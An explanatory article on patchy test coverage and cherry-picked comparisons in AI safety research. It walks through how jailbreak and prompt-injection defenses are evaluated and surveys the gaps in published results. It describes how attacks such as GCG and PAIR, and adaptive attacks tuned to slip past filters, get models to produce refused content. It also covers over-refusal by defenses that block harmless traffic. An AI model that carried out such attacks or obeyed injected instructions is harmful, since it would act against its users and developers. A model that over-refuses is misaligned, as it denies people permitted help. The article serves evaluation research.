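# Patchy Evaluation Coverage and Selective Comparison in AI Safety Research

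## How safety methods are tested and what a fair comparison needs

A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to do harm, such as a filter in front of a chatbot, a training procedure, or an edit to the model itself. Researchers who propose one normally publish a table of test results, which readers use to decide whether the new method works and whether it beats older ones. Two problems make such tables hard to trust. Patchy coverage means that many pairings of a method with a test have no result, whatever the reason. Selective comparison means that researchers choose what to report based on how the results turn out, or how they expect them to. Both problems can occur in any branch of machine learning, but they matter more in safety research because many safety methods are defenses, which have to withstand a person who is trying to make the system misbehave.

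*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such threats to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's interests.

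### From a claim to a results table

Suppose a team has built a chatbot filter that blocks requests it classifies as harmful and passes the rest to the model unchanged. The team believes the filter stops jailbreaks and now has to show it.

A fair test starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, a team testing a filter might write that its attacker wants usable instructions for a crime, knows how the filter works, has a copy of the model, and can send any text but no images. The team should assume the attacker knows how the filter works because, under an old rule of cryptography that Carlini and colleagues follow, a defender should never count on keeping the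 design secret.

The team next chooses a set of harmful requests. Public collections include AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts. To save money, the team draws a small sample of 50. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, and 50 requests give a wider one.

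An attack turns each request into something the model may answer. The team considers two well-known attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's internal gradients to tune a string of odd-looking text that it appends to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the replies. The team could also use an existing list of old jailbreak prompts. That would be a static attack, meaning one fixed in advance without regard to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker should build it after the defense is complete, limited only by the threat model. Running GCG with its default settings does not meet that standard. A filter may easily catch GCG's gibberish, but an attacker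 who knew about the filter would tune the string to get past both the filter and the model.

The team also needs target models to protect and attack. It picks Vicuna and Llama 2, two older open models that run on modest hardware.

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. A simple rule counts any response that contains no stock refusal phrase. Better judges use stricter criteria, but these vary. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are, while JailbreakRadar accepts help that is incomplete or presented as fiction. The best of the six, JADES, matched human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses.

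With these choices made, the team can compute its headline number, the attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge passes at least one of up to } K \text{ responses to goal } i\right]$$

where *n* is the number of harmful goals and *K* is the response budget, the number of responses an attack may draw for each goal. The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The name is a little misleading, since the formula gives the share of goals reached and not the share of attempts that worked. For a defense, lower is better.

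Last, the team chooses baselines, the simpler or earlier methods it compares its own method to. The obvious baseline is the model with no defense. The team reports that GCG succeeds on 90% of goals against undefended Vicuna and on 4% with the filter.

### The comparison grid

To find out whether this filter beats an older one, a reader has to combine results from two papers. The natural way to do this is in a grid, with methods as rows and tests as columns. All the numbers in this grid are invented.

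| | GCG on Vicuna | GCG on Llama 2 | PAIR on Vicuna | Adaptive attack on Vicuna | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90% | 40% | 70% | | 1% |
| New filter | 4% | 2% | | | |
| Older filter | | | 12% | | 3% |

Each team's own table may have looked complete, because authors report only the attacks they ran. The gaps appear only when someone combines the tables. Here the two filters have no tested attack in common, so a reader who concludes that 4% beats 12% is comparing results from different attacks. Testing every combination is possible but laborious. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on each of six undefended models and reported all 114 results before they tested any defense.

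Even results in the same column may not be comparable, because two teams that both report "ASR on Vicuna" may have used different requests. Beyer and colleagues list studies that cut a dataset down to 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little explanation of which prompts they kept. That choice can matter a good deal. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paid outsiders to extract answers to ten dangerous questions from a guarded model, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Using only the hard questions would have made the same defense look much stronger.

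Results can also depend on the choice of attack. R2D2 is a defense that trains a model against the GCG attack. Beyer and colleagues note that it also holds up fairly well against other attacks that, like GCG, try to make the model begin its response with a set phrase, but that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies far less on such a phrase. Results vary at least as much between target models. In Luo and Han's grid, the DSN attack reached 97 of 100 goals on Llama 2 and 2 of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.

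Studies may measure different quantities, or they may use the same metric name but count or judge successes differently. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for systems that search the web in many rounds and write up what they find, counts more than ten measures of success in 34 works, including citation rate, infection rate and leakage rate, that can't be converted into one another. Even ASR depends on the counting rule. If an attack gets ten tries at each goal and succeeds exactly once per goal, its ASR is 100% by the formula above but 10% when averaged over all responses. The choice of judge also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% when a keyword rule was used and 2.7% when a language model followed StrongReject's scoring instructions, partly because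 some responses merely translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers read.

The response budget, meaning the number of tries allowed per goal, is easy to overlook. When Luo and Han sent Vicuna plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, 58% of goals succeeded within five tries and 98% within 80. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. A 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. An attack with a large budget may therefore beat one with a smaller budget even if it is no better on any single try.

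A fair test also needs to compare a safety method with the undefended model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent a model harmful requests as pictures of text. With a guard that can read images, the system refused 100 of 100, and the guard made 99 of those refusals. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91, but the model made all of those refusals. Comparing the text-only guard with the undefended model would have shown that the guard added nothing. Without that baseline, a team could have credited the guard with all 91 refusals.

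Test conditions probably have to match more closely than most readers assume. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one model with several reasonable settings for details such as the prompt template and numerical precision, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. These details alone could therefore produce a ten-point gap between two papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formally require that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and that each rate measure its quantity validly. Researchers have not settled on a protocol that would ensure this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and report that organizations still differ in their threat models, budgets, judges and reporting habits.

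### What a blank cell can mean

Anyone can detect patchy coverage by counting the blanks in a grid of methods and evaluations, but selective comparison is harder to detect because readers can seldom see how researchers chose which cells to fill.

Some scores are missing because the tests take too much computation. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG, with default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text) for each request. For the imaginary team, adding one more target model would mean another 12.8 million passes over its 50 requests. Outside safety research, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes missing scores as increasingly common in language benchmarks, because some systems are too expensive to run on some tasks.

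Other blanks follow from a narrower claim. The team promised protection against text and said nothing about images, so it owes nobody an image column. Carlini and colleagues are firm on this. An attack from outside the stated threat model may teach people something useful about the defense's limits, but it does not refute the claim. (It may well show that the claim was too narrow to be of much use.)

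Some blanks are also there because the team got an unwelcome result or expected one. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) points out that researchers who propose a new algorithm have to show a significant improvement, which gives them a reason to pick datasets that suit it, and that results reported on only a few datasets can be highly biased. The team may have run PAIR, seen the filter fail, and dropped the column. It may also have guessed that the filter would fail and never run PAIR, in which case there is no suppressed result to find.

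A results table does not show why some results are missing, but the reason affects what a reader should infer. Gaps unrelated to the results make a method's average less precise, while gaps where the method does badly bias the average in its favor, and adding more tests chosen in the same way does not correct that bias. Selection can also affect a complete table, since researchers can choose a weak baseline or settle on a judge after seeing the scores.

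### Average case and worst case

A blank cell in a results table does limited damage to an ordinary performance claim. If a translation system has results for nine languages out of ten, the gap matters only to people who need the tenth. The developer's claim is about average performance, and the average over most of the languages is usually a fair guide to that.

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best against a defense, so the relevant measure is the maximum attack success rate (ASR) over every attack the threat model allows. Suppose a filter holds ASR to 1% under nine attacks, but a tenth, untested attack succeeds on 90% of goals. The average over all ten is 9.9%, but an attacker who finds the tenth gets 90%. The tested attacks give only a lower bound on the maximum, and testing another attack can raise that bound but never lower it.

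Even the highest success rate among several attacks can understate how vulnerable a system is. If two attacks each succeed on a different 50 of 100 requests, each scores 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all 100. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend taking the most damaging attack for each input, then averaging across inputs.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which no finite set of tests can do. Random testing is especially weak. They calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, whereas an adversary deliberately looks for the fault. They therefore insist on adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break twelve published defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success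 rates near zero.

Average-case results can still be useful. An operator might install a filter only to stop casual users who copy old jailbreaks from a forum, and a static test on old jailbreaks is roughly the right one for that purpose. Nasr and colleagues allow that filters of this kind have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, while Carlini and colleagues regard non-adaptive testing as of very limited use. Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers state whether they are making an average-case or a worst-case claim. A team that tests against a static list and then writes that its filter "defends against jailbreaks" is using average-case evidence to support a worst-case claim.

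### Refusing everything

A filter that blocks all requests gets a perfect score against every attack in the grid, but it is useless, and the ASR columns alone cannot show this. Evaluating a defense therefore requires at least two further measurements. One is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers test with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. The other is usefulness, the quality of the answers that do get through, which Luo and Han measure by how often a judge prefers the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. A defense can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and Beyer and colleagues complain that many defense papers report general ability but not over-refusal.

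Work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how much a comparison could miss if it doesn't report attack resistance and refusal rate for the same system. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. Their prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts to find a jailbreak that worked across all ten of their questions, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The paper tested this version with automated attacks, not with the paid outsiders who had attacked the prototype. The human-testing result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, as a close reading of the abstract makes clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,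 Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported both results for a single system, which was tested by human attackers and refused 0.05% of production traffic. It used one-fortieth of the compute of a heavier classifier built during the same work.

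## How choosing tests can change which method looks best

Selective gaps in a comparison grid can make the wrong method look best even if every number in the grid is correct. An invented example shows how large the effect can be.

### Two defenses and six attacks

Suppose someone runs the same six attacks against defense A and defense B, with the same target model, requests and judge. The ASRs in the table are invented.

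| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Attack 6 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 5% | 10% | 60% | 55% | 20% | 70% | 36.7% | 70% |
| Defense B | 15% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

Across all the attacks, B is the better defense on average and in the worst case. But if a paper reports only attacks 1, 2 and 5, A has a mean ASR of 11.7% and B has a mean of 21.7%. A's highest ASR is also lower, at 20% compared with 30% for B. The paper could truthfully report that A cuts ASR almost in half compared with B.

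There are 20 ways to choose three attacks out of six, and this is the only one that favors A. Drawing three attacks at random would therefore lead someone to pick the wrong defense one time in 20, but anyone who had seen the whole table could deliberately choose the three that favor A. A random draw is more likely to favor A when it includes fewer attacks. A wins on three of the six single attacks and on three of the 15 pairs. On four attacks it can tie B's mean but not beat it, and on five or six it always loses.

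A's designers could end up with the wrong three attacks without seeing the table. Suppose A is a gibberish detector, and attacks 1, 2 and 5 all append gibberish to the request. A's designers have been thinking about those attacks and probably already have code for them.

The worst case is harder to distort than the mean in one respect. If the paper adds attack 3 to its three attacks, the two means tie at 23.75%, but A's highest rate rises to 60% while B's stays at 30%. A looks better on the worst case only if the paper leaves out all three strong attacks, which can easily happen if nobody has built them yet.

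### Apparent gains from noise

In the example, A really does beat B on three attacks. Selection can also produce an apparent gain when there is no real difference anywhere. Suppose a team compares a method that has no effect with a baseline on ten benchmarks, and each time uses a statistical test at the 5% level. A useless method passes such a test 5% of the time. The chance that it passes at least one of the ten is

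$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

*Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data*, a statistics paper for biologists, calculates the chance of at least one false positive across ten measured outcomes. With 14 independent benchmarks, each tested at a 5% significance threshold, that chance passes 50%. Each added benchmark gives the researcher another try at a positive result, just as repeating a request gives an attacker another try at getting a model to comply.

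The 40% figure assumes that the method has no effect on any of the ten benchmarks. It also assumes that each test is one-sided, so all false alarms are apparent gains. With two-sided tests, half the false alarms would be apparent losses, and the chance of at least one apparent gain would fall to 22%. Finally, the figure assumes that the results are independent, so a lucky result on one benchmark doesn't make a lucky result on another more likely.

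Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that benchmark tasks are rarely independent, because they often share data sources, design choices or evaluation protocols. Attacks are probably not independent either, since a defense that stops GCG is more likely than average to stop closely related attacks. In *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, Bishop, Lakens and Sainani (2023) use a formula that converts a set of correlated measures into an "effective number" of independent ones. By that formula, ten measures with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair count as about four, which lowers the chance of at least one false gain from 40% to about 20%. If the measures are perfectly correlated, they amount to a single test, and the chance is 5%.

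Correlation also has a drawback, which is that false gains cluster in the same studies. The ten benchmarks produce half a false gain per study on average, however strongly they correlate, so if fewer studies have any false gains, those studies must have more of them. A study with any false gains has 1.25 on average when the benchmarks are independent, and two or three when the correlation is 0.8. A reader could easily mistake wins on three similar benchmarks for a replicated finding when the same chance variation produced all three.

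*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* proves that making authors report more benchmarks does not solve the problem if they can still choose fewer than half of those available. Suppose a method's gains and losses across datasets are noise with an average of zero. The best third of a large batch of datasets will average about 1.1 standard deviations above zero, whatever the size of the batch. But the average needed for statistical significance shrinks as the number of reported datasets grows, from about 0.52 standard deviations for ten datasets to 0.16 for 100. A cherry-picked set of 100 therefore looks more convincing than a cherry-picked set of ten. Readers need to know what share of the available tests a paper reports, because the raw count can mislead.

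### Demonstrations on real data

Several groups have deliberately tried to change which method looks best by choosing which real datasets to test on. None of them worked on AI safety, but the same reasoning applies to any field where researchers choose the tests they use to compare methods.

The UCR archive is a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, which are measurements in order of time, such as a heart trace. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) set out to show that a bad idea can be made to look good. Their baseline gives a new series the label of the most similar series in the training data, measured by ordinary point-by-point (Euclidean) distance. Their "novel" method, FQT, does the same after removing the first quarter of every series. They wrote a mock results section, using real numbers, in which FQT beats the baseline on all 20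 datasets listed. On one of them, CBF, the error rate falls from 14.8% to 8.0%.

The archive held 85 datasets before that year's expansion. If a win means cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point, FQT wins on 19 of them and loses or draws on the other 66. The losses are generally bigger than the wins, and accuracy on the MedicalImages dataset drops by 23 points. The mock table contains 19 gains of at least one point and one of 0.8, so Dau and colleagues had apparently included every clear win in the archive.

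Dau and colleagues concede that a reviewer who read what FQT does would probably reject it, whatever its results in the table. But they reply that many algorithms have the same record, "a lot worse on most, a little better on a few", and that authors could describe many of these in ways that sound plausible.

FQT was an unknown method, but *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* shows that choosing datasets can also reverse the ranking of two famous ones, logistic regression and gradient boosting. Logistic regression predicts a category from a weighted sum of the inputs, while gradient boosting combines many small decision trees and usually does better. The researchers ran both on 66 two-category datasets, using a scale where always guessing the more common category scores zero and perfect accuracy scores one. Logistic regression scored 0.13 lower on average. They then kept only the five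 datasets that favored it most. On those five, logistic regression was significantly better in a standard statistical test, with a p-value of about 0.0026, meaning that a result this strong should occur about three times in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Although there are nearly nine million ways to pick five datasets from 66, a researcher can find the most favorable five just by sorting the results.

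The same experiment also tested a way to detect the cherry-picking. An inspector drew five datasets at random from the 66, ran the comparison on them, and tested whether the published five had a suspiciously higher average. The inspector detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. This is encouraging, but the published five were the most extreme choice possible, and a milder selection would be harder to detect. The inspector also has to run both methods again. To correct the published p-value without new experiments, a reader would have to know how many datasets the authors chose from, which is usually hard to find out.

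Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, asked how many forecasting methods could be made to look like the best. They ranked 13 methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, by forecast error on 13 standard datasets. For each method, they then looked for the small set of datasets on which it ranked highest. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets.

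| Datasets reported | Methods that can rank first | Methods that can rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets are chosen, six of the 13 methods can each come first, and ten can each place in the top three. Two of the deep learning methods, Informer and TCN, rank anywhere from first to last on single datasets, but a careful choice can make Informer the best method on sets of up to five datasets and TCN the best on sets of up to six. The ranks of ETS, a classical method that tied for the best median rank, varied much less.

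Roque and colleagues estimate that reporting six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%, although 77% of methods could still reach the top three. This is consistent with the proof about reporting more benchmarks, because six datasets are almost half of a pool of 13, which leaves a researcher less room to choose. Reporting six of the UCR archive's 85 datasets would give much weaker protection.

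Datasets are only one of the things a researcher can choose. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalyzed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The original study used 18 datasets. Nießl and colleagues varied four decisions:

- which datasets to include, with nine options such as all 18 or only those with many patients
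- which of two accuracy measures to use
- how to fill in a score when a method crashed, with four options
- how to combine scores across datasets, with four options such as the mean or the median

That makes 288 versions of the study, and a researcher could defend each of them. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second at best. The remaining method, a reference that ignores everything about the individual patient, came third at best. Ten of the 13 methods also came last or tied for last in at least one version.

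Because no honest researcher would run all 288 versions and publish the most flattering, Nießl and colleagues also simulated something closer to ordinary practice. In this simulation, a researcher makes the four decisions one at a time and at each step keeps the option that most helps a favorite method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes from the original design. The choices of accuracy measure and datasets moved the rankings most. The effect of the accuracy measure suggests that the choice of judge could also change rankings in safety research, since judges vary at least as much as the accuracy measures in this study.

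The survival study is in some ways more worrying than FQT, because every option in it is defensible, whereas Roque and colleagues allowed any combination of datasets. Nießl and colleagues believe that very few researchers intend to cheat. A researcher may sincerely try a second accuracy measure because the first gave a puzzling result, and may still stop trying measures once the method they favor comes out ahead.

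### The benchmark lottery

The same distortion can arise even if no researcher makes a biased choice. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method succeeds partly because it happens to suit the tasks its field has adopted, and that many other sets of tasks would have been just as reasonable.

Their main evidence comes from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks whose official score is an average. They recalculated the ranking of about 55 models for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores may have been close, which would make the lead easier to overturn than it would be among very different systems.

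On Long Range Arena, a suite that tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues examined individually. Leaving out a single task could put either of two other models in first place. Averaging scores favors models that perform consistently across tasks, which may or may not be what a user wants.

How a field settles on its tasks is harder to measure. Dehghani and colleagues describe a loop in which reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks, authors learn to supply them, and the benchmarks become compulsory regardless of their quality. Their example is GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used it. In seven of GLUE's eight tasks, a model must relate two or more pieces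 of text, a format that they argue favors transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. They suggest that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs, though this is speculation because nobody can rerun the field's history.

Reporting every result from a standard suite prevents researchers from picking favorable tests, but it doesn't remove any bias in the suite itself. A comparison that included every GLUE score would still favor one kind of model. Similarly, if a standard set of jailbreaks consisted mostly of GCG and its relatives, the field would overrate defenses that detect gibberish, even if every paper reported results for the whole set.

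Dehghani and colleagues write that in fields without a standard suite of tests, researchers "(potentially unknowingly)" tend to find experimental setups that fit their models. They point to research on recommender systems, where papers split the same data differently and use different metrics, and where changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two methods.

Later work has extended these results to newer leaderboards. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of subjects in a language-model test can reverse the order of two models, even when the overall ranking stays broadly the same. Oh paired the top models within each of ten public leaderboards, which covered language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, and calculated how many datasets would have to be removed to reverse the order of each of the 1,702 pairs. Removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer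 was enough for 32% of pairs on the most stable leaderboard and 75% on the least stable. The most stable leaderboard, for speech recognition, has only eight datasets, so removing just one was enough to reverse those 32% of pairs.

Oh also tested whether larger benchmarks are safer, using MMLU, an exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The share of comparisons that failed at least one of three checks (a meaningful gap, wins on most subjects, and an order that holds when subjects are removed) was about the same with seven subjects as with 57. The share fell when Oh compared the top 60 models instead of the top ten, a larger group with many more lopsided pairs. Choosing tests can therefore distort comparisons most among close rivals at the top of a ranking, where authors most often claim to have the best method.

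### Possible and actual distortion

These studies show that the choice of tests can change a ranking, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers had results for every method on every test and deliberately searched them for misleading subsets. An author with a limited budget and incomplete results may never do that.

There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and 46% of the forecasting methods rank first under at least one of those choices. This figure does not measure how many published methods owe their reputation to a lucky or dishonest choice. It would be the same if every author in the field picked datasets at random.

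Published tables rarely show whether researchers chose datasets based on the results. Dau and colleagues quote three papers that used only part of the UCR archive without explaining why, and say they cannot tell whether any of these papers selected datasets that way. Measuring how often selection misleads readers would require a count of the tests that published papers include and omit, and some record of the tests that researchers ran but did not report.

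## Counts of what published papers test and compare

Researchers have measured how patchy test coverage is in neural network pruning and software security, two fields near AI safety, by reading papers and recording which tests each one includes. In AI safety, reviewers have mostly counted attacks, benchmarks and research topics, so there is much less evidence on how papers compare defenses.

### Pruning papers

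Pruning shrinks a neural network by removing some of its parameters, the numbers it learned during training. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers to find out which technique gives the best trade-off between size and accuracy. They concluded that they could not tell, because the papers had too few tests in common.

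The researchers began with widely cited pruning papers and the papers that cite them, then went through a year of proceedings from five conferences. Whenever a paper in the collection compared its method with another pruning paper, they added that one too. Barring oversights, the collection includes every pruning paper that its members compare themselves with, so the researchers could count comparisons and trace who had compared with whom across the whole set.

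More than a quarter of the papers compare with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compare with exactly one. Nearly all compare with three or fewer. Dozens of recent methods, many from peer-reviewed papers, do not appear as a comparison in any later paper. Blalock and colleagues found no progression in which each new paper beat the one or two clear leaders of its time. Such a progression would have made a few comparisons enough.

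The papers also have few tests in common. They used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on the ImageNet photo collection, appears in only 22 papers. Fourteen combinations appear in four or more papers each, for a total of 139 uses, and the other 181 appear in one to three papers each. In a table with a row for each paper and a column for each combination, 96% to 98% of the 15,795 cells would be blank.

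A few columns of the grid filled in by every paper would be enough to rank the methods, but the field lacked even those. Three of the six most common combinations use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models classify with over 99% accuracy. Only 37 of the 81 papers report a result on any of the four most common combinations that don't use MNIST.

Some results that appear to measure the same thing are not comparable. Three papers report the number of operations needed to run the AlexNet network on ImageNet as 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. Some papers use "pruned %" for the share of parameters removed, and others use it for the share kept. Attack success rates (ASR) in safety research are also hard to compare for this reason.

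### Software security papers

Van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, audited papers that propose defenses for ordinary software. They took every such paper with benchmark results from four leading security conferences, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015. These defenses slow down the software they protect, and authors want to show that the slowdown is small. The audit mostly covers these speed measurements. The auditors considered unbiased tests of security itself much harder to do.

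Two people independently checked each paper for 22 faults, three of which are forms of selective benchmarking. They called the faults "crimes" as a deliberate exaggeration, and they found no evidence of intentional cheating.

| Fault | Papers it could apply to | Papers with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing the kinds of work that the defense might slow down | 50 | 16 (32%) |
| Running only part of a standard benchmark suite without a good reason | 42 | 28 (67%) |
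| Testing too narrow a range of settings | 48 | 7 (15%), including unclear cases |

At least one of the three faults appears in 40 of the 50 papers. The most common one can matter a good deal. Eighteen papers used SPEC CPU, a suite of test programs, and the slowdown often differed at least tenfold between the best and worst program. Four papers dropped some of the programs without mentioning it and still reported an overall average. The auditors accepted omissions that had a clear reason, such as a prototype built for C and C++ skipping the programs written in Fortran.

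Five papers tested their defenses on an unsystematic selection of known software vulnerabilities. This is the closest parallel to designers testing a jailbreak defense on a few attacks they chose themselves.

Only 15 of the 50 papers compare their system with another one, so such comparisons are even rarer than in pruning. Two of the 15 compare only with the authors' own earlier work, and four treat a competitor unfairly, for instance by quoting the figure for its unoptimized version when an optimized one was available.

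Faults were as common in 2015 as in 2010, at 30% of those possible in each year, counting unclear cases. In 2010, 4 of 9 papers used partial suites without justification, compared with 24 of 33 in 2015, but the 2010 sample is too small to establish a rise.

### Published attacks and the benchmarks that cover them

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the range of published attacks on language models is covered by public benchmarks. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers dated from 2023 to the first half of 2026 from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the attacks mentioned in each paper, excluding those that tamper with a model's training, which gave 6,366 mentions. Papers often use different names for the same attack (GCG has 29 names across 376 papers), so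 the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 2,521 attacks.

They sorted these attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types. At least one attack from the papers belongs to each of 401 types. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by working out what an attacker could do. They then placed every type in a matrix with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the kind of protection that the attack gets around:

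- *Instructions*: the attacker overrides the instructions that the model is supposed to follow.
- *Persuasion*: the attacker deceives the model, for example through role play.
- *Obfuscation*: the attacker disguises the request so that filters miss it. GCG's gibberish belongs here.
- *Other media*: the attacker uses images or sound to avoid protections made for text.
- *Indirect injection*: the attacker uses prompt injection.
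- *Internals*: the attacker interferes with the model's inner workings or with how it picks each word.

The numbers in the table are attack types. The letters mark cells that three main benchmarks cover: H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

| Aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Other media | Indirect injection | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get around safety training | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
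| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench has 18 attack methods, all meant to get around safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or banking software. Together the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four if we exclude those where HarmBench has only a few methods. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells.

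HarmBench shares no cell with the other two. Iyer and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as non-overlapping, but their mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. This overlap is useful because if one team tests its defense on InjecAgent and another uses AgentDojo, the two defenses have at least faced the same kind of attack.

Coverage is much higher if each attack type counts equally. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or about 80%, because benchmark designers and attack researchers have concentrated on the same cells. Without the two partly covered cells, the share drops to 55%.

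Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. They argue that some cells hold few types because researchers have neglected them, and that weighting by type confuses research attention with danger. The objection is fair, but weighting cells equally is also arbitrary. It gives the one known way to disrupt a service through obfuscation as much weight as the 125 ways to get around safety training through obfuscation. The number of types also depends on how finely the researchers divided the attacks, since a single type, altered images, included 126 different attacks. Neither weighting accounts for how often attackers use each method or how much harm it does, which an operator would need to know to learn how much of the real risk a benchmark covers.

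Under either weighting, none of the six benchmarks tests attacks meant to disrupt a service or attacks on a model's internals. Researchers have published strong attacks of both kinds. One makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens, which raises the operator's bill. Teams that claim to stop either kind of attack have no standard test for comparing their defenses.

### What safety benchmarks measure

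Some gaps in what papers test probably come from the benchmarks they use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 24 measure only unsafe behavior, 12 report usefulness as a separate score, 3 combine safety and usefulness in one score, and 1 explicitly tests for over-refusal.

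A team that tests its defense on one of the 24 safety-only benchmarks has no usefulness score to publish, so the missing score may reflect the benchmark's design rather than a wish to hide a loss of usefulness. The team could still have run a second benchmark. Li and colleagues gave each benchmark only one label, so the count of one for over-refusal may be a little low, because a benchmark that reports usefulness separately can also expose an agent that refuses harmless tasks.

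Coverage of different risks is also uneven. Nine of the 40 benchmarks mainly concern dangers that arise when several agents interact, and seven mainly concern attacks on an agent's memory or stored state. None mainly concerns robustness and reliability, although seven touch on it. This category includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords the same situation. A high count does not guarantee thorough testing. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with a fixed set of tools, and six of them do not measure usefulness.

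In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds using the Rumsfeld matrix. This risk-management tool separates risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

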